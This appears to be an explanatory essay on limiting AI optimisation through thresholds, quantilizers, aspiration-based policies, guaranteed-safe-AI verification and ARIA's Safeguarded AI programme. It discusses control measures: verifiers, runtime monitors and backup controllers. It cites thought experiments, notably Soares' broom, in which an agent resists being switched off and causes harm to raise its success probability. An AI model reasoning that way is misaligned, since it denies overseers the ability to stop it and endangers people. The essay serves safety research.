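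In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, a survey of methods for controlling systems under risk, Wang and Chapman (2021) give three conditions for worst-case methods to be suitable. Engineers must be able to bound the disturbances with enough confidence, the bounds must not change unexpectedly, and the resulting policy must not be too cautious to use. They report that these methods have been very successful in aerospace, but warn that the usual assumption of bounded disturbances does not suit every application.

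A set of models that is too broad also causes ties. If the set includes a model in which the robot's brakes always fail, every policy that moves the robot may have a minimum probability of 0. The worst-case rule ignores improvements outside the worst case. With two models, a policy that satisfies the specification with probability 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other ties with a policy that satisfies it with probability 0.1 in both.

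### Maximisation without a stopping point

One advantage of a threshold over maximisation is that a policy can meet it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI system whose goal is to make at least one million paperclips. After making them, the system still cannot be certain that it counted correctly. Making more paperclips or building better counting instruments slightly raises the probability that it has reached its goal, so it never has a reason to stop.

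Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia* to make the same point in a 2017 talk. The broom's utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. Even if the cauldron is full with probability 0.9999, the broom can raise the probability by pouring in more water, and it also has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

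The utility in both examples is two-valued. The probability of reaching its upper bound is always below 1, so there is always something left to gain. The argument does not apply when the probability is exactly 1. In the choice between safe and risky procedures for finishing a task, the safe one satisfies "not failed until finished" with probability 1 according to the model, and nothing can improve on that. An agent that doubts its model, however, would assign a lower probability.

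The argument also assumes that further effort doesn't lower the agent's utility. Suppose the remaining doubt is 0.01 and each check halves it. If each check subtracts 0.0001 from the agent's utility, the agent makes six checks and stops, because the seventh would raise the probability by only about 0.00008. But the penalty has to include everything the designer wants to protect. If it covers only the agent's electricity use, the agent still has a reason to take any action that raises the probability and uses little electricity, even one that harms people.

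The damage this could do depends on the agent's abilities. A robot that can only move around a building may waste a day checking its deliveries, but an agent that can buy equipment, write software or influence people has many more ways to gain the last fraction of a per cent of probability.

### Rules for stopping at good enough

The simplest alternative is to accept any policy that satisfies the specification with probability at least 0.99. The agent then has no reason to go from 0.99 to 0.9999. But the policy with the highest probability also passes, so the threshold does not exclude the extreme behaviour it was meant to prevent. If ordinary policies only reach 0.95, the agent must even look for something more unusual.

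Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2016 to limit optimisation. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes them as agents that choose at random from the top few per cent of a "base distribution" over actions, ranked by expected return. The base distribution could, for example, consist of plans that a human might write.

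Suppose that 0.1 per cent of such plans satisfy the requirement with probability 0.999, another 2 per cent with probability 0.97, and the rest with lower probabilities. A maximiser picks a plan with probability 0.999. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 per cent gets a 0.999 plan a tenth of the time and a 0.97 plan otherwise, so it succeeds with probability about 0.973.

The quantilizer scores lower, but it limits harms that the score leaves out. It makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as in the base distribution. If one human plan in a million would cause a disaster, the quantilizer chooses such a plan with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Taylor shows more generally that if an agent samples from the top fraction q, its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, for any nonnegative measure of harm.

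The guarantee depends on the base distribution, so it is of little use if ordinary plans are already dangerous or if nobody can sample from them. The risk also accumulates, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per choice becomes about a 10 per cent chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 independent choices. A larger q lowers this risk, but also the chance of success.

Dima and colleagues replace maximisation with aspirations. The user chooses one or more quantities to measure and a convex set of acceptable expected totals, and the agent must keep its expected totals inside that set. In their example, a shopper wants ten pieces of fruit, in any combination of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. Their method covers finite models in which a run never returns to an earlier state.

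If the measured quantity is 1 for a satisfying run and 0 for a violating one, its expected total is the satisfaction probability. Suppose that the aspiration is exactly 0.8. The method computes the probabilities for two reference policies, say 0.5 and 0.99, and notes that 0.8 is about 61 per cent of the way between them. After each step, it sets a new target 61 per cent of the way between the reference policies' probabilities in the new state. For example, an action might lead with equal probability to two states:

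| State | Lower reference | Higher reference | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 1 | 0.767 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.833 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.8 |

The average target is still 0.8, so the agent can handle each state separately and meet the original aspiration overall.

This leaves the agent some choice of actions. It can select an action by any criterion, such as how unusual the action is. If that action would push the expected total too high or too low, the agent can mix it with others that compensate. The algorithm gives the selected action as much probability as the aspiration allows. Dima and colleagues discuss several safety criteria for this choice. These criteria are heuristic, so the method's guarantee covers the expected totals but not unmeasured side effects.

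Another objection is that the guarantee holds only on average. A shopper who tosses a coin and buys either 20 pieces of fruit for 20 euros or nothing meets the aspiration in expectation, although no single trip has the intended result. An aspiration of 0.8 can also make an agent fail deliberately when it could succeed every time. Setting the aspiration to "0.8 or more" removes this problem, but the set of acceptable policies then includes the maximiser's policy again, and avoiding that policy depends entirely on the safety criteria.

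Neither quantilization nor aspiration-based choice agrees with expected utility. A quantilizer sometimes takes a plan with satisfaction probability 0.97 when one with 0.999 is available. With an aspiration between 0.75 and 0.85, policies with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9 are both unacceptable, but an even mixture of them, with probability 0.8, is acceptable. The best argument for such rules is that the stated requirement leaves out things that matter. If it left out nothing, accepting a lower satisfaction probability would have no benefit.

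### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose to control advanced AI systems with acceptance rules of this kind. In their approach, a world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification according to the model. The specification can be a PCTL formula. The evidence can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation.

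In their formal definition, the specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a world model. The verifier computes or bounds this value, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. If that set is the interval from 0.99 to 1, for example, the requirement is a probability threshold.

To "relieve optimisation pressure", Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications to have bounded values, so that a system can satisfy them completely. A bound alone does not achieve this, because the utilities of the paperclip maker and the broom are also bounded. The permissible set matters more, since a system can reach 0.99 and stop there. But the definition does not require the system to stop, and a system built to maximise something else also meets the definition if it passes the check.

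The world model can return a set of probability distributions for each state and action. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this especially for modelling people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The verifier then has to check the specification against every behaviour in the set, which is the worst-case rule. If the set at each step does not depend on earlier steps, the environment can react, which can lower the score, as in the two-toss example.

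An error in the model weakens the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably satisfies a specification over n steps, with a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. In the real world, the policy should then satisfy the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If a system takes one step a second and its model has a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, a proof that the specification holds with probability 1 guarantees only about 0.92 over one day. Keeping the guarantee at 0.99 requires the model to be wrong less than about once in 8.6 million steps. One proposal is to verify the system for a limited period, then stop it or move it to a safe state unless it passes verification again. The proposal also includes monitors that detect when the model's predictions are failing, and a trustworthy backup controller.

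Critics might object that the world is too complex for such models. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that models can include their own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model makes explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. This last argument is less convincing, because a system may predict the world well without anyone being able to extract a model from it that people can check.

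Some of their specifications depend on more than the trace. In one definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome that is worse than a default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a surgical robot operates on two patients and both die, with identical traces. The robot may have harmed one patient, who would have recovered with a different operation, but not the other, who would have died anyway. A utility over traces assigns both cases the same value unless the traces record what would have happened.

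### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds related work through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings with mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

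*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the current version of the programme's thesis, still includes specifications in probabilistic temporal logic. One example limits how much the system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome above what it would be if the system did nothing. If that baseline probability is 0.02 and the limit allows an increase of 0.001, a policy passes when its probability of harm is at most 0.021.

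The thesis also treats the choice of acceptable risk as a separate problem. A verifier can check whether a probability of harm is below 0.001, but not whether 0.001 is the right limit. Ammann wants methods that help the people affected deliberate about risks, and bargaining solutions that combine their preferences even when information about those preferences is incomplete.

In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped a planned machine-learning phase of the programme because AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million reserved for it to software tools for mathematical modelling and verification. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the programme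 now concentrates on making society more resilient.

According to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann now directs the programme and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, but the existing projects will run to completion. It is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The next deadline for further proposals is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for applicants, *ARIA*. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

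A proof that a program has no bug of a certain kind covers every input, so it needs no estimate of how likely each input is. Probability bounds matter more for power grids, supply chains and medical devices, where the environment is random and the model may be wrong. As the tools improve, Ammann hopes to extend them to such systems.
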